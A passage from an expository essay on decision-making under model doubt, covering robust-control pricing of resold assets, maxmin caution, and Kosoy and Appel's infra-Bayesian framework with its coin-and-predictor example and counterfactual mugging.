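An agent that follows this rule may never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models explain the results of a cautious policy well. As its doubts about the models fade, the bank tries a bolder policy. The models explain those results badly, so its doubts return and it goes back to the cautious policy. Doubt reduces some mistakes, such as working too much because of a misunderstood tax schedule, but Lanzani finds that it can worsen correlation neglect, the start-up's error about its milestones.

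### When caution disappears from the price

Caution may not help people who care mainly about what others will do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model traders who buy an asset mostly to resell it. They all use the same reference model and the type of penalty Hansen and Sargent use.

Suppose the asset pays $1 if a project succeeds, and the model puts the chance of success at 80 percent. Each trader doubts the model enough that they would pay only 50 cents for an asset they had to keep. If in every period the owner has a 90 percent chance of reselling the asset and must otherwise keep it, the price rises to about 78 cents by the paper's equation. If the chance of resale is 99 percent, the price is almost exactly 80 cents, as if nobody doubted the model.

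The traders' doubts matter less because each has only a small stake in whether the project succeeds. If the true chance is 50 percent, whoever keeps an asset bought for 78 cents loses 28 cents on average, although nobody would have paid that much to buy it at the start and keep it. Catonini and Lanzani cite this result as evidence that a wrong model can badly hurt agents in coordination games even when they worry that it is wrong.

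The maxmin rule does better here. Traders who think the chance of success is between 50 and 80 percent will pay 50 cents however likely they are to resell, because their caution doesn't shrink with the stake. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a version of this for maxmin traders with private information, provided their plans are consistent over time. But maxmin caution can also push prices too low. In another of their examples, only one of two traders is still unsure after seeing their private information, and only in some situations. If resale is nearly certain and the traders were very unsure at first, the price still falls almost to the lowest amount the asset could pay, even when one trader knows it will pay the highest amount.

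### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, combines credal sets with learning. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one. The agent has a prior over these sets and learns which of them fit its observations.

Suppose a coin lands heads on every odd-numbered round, but on even-numbered rounds Oscar, who can predict the agent, chooses the side. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign some probability to heads on the even rounds, and if it bets by that probability, Oscar can beat it. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "odd rounds are heads, and even rounds could be anything", which is the set of all distributions that predict heads on odd rounds. Once it has learned this, it can bet on the odd rounds and decline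 to bet on the even ones.

Kosoy argues more broadly that an agent can use only hypotheses simple enough for it to compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the whole world is that simple. This belief is false if the world contains the agent itself or someone who can predict the agent. An agent that uses a set of distributions can describe the simple part of such a world without making any claim about the rest.

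If the truth lies within one of the agent's sets of distributions, the agent learns this and uses it, even if no single distribution it could compute is correct. In the long run, it should do about as well as the best plan against the worst distribution in that set. Kosoy and Appel have since proved regret bounds for learners of this kind. The guarantee doesn't apply if every set leaves out the truth, and it is weak if the right set is very broad. For example, if Oscar alternated heads and tails on the even rounds, the agent would profit only if it also had a narrower hypothesis that described the pattern.

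Kosoy says that if an agent updates every distribution in a set separately, its later choices conflict with its earlier plans, as they did with the ticket on the fair coin. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced plain sets with more general mathematical objects, which let an agent update on new information and still follow its original plan.

According to Kosoy, the framework also handles problems such as the counterfactual mugging, where the best plan is to pay the predictor even after losing the coin toss. An infra-Bayesian agent that pays for this reason is presumably as vulnerable as an updateless agent to far-fetched claims from supposed benefactors, unless it is willing to revise its original prior.
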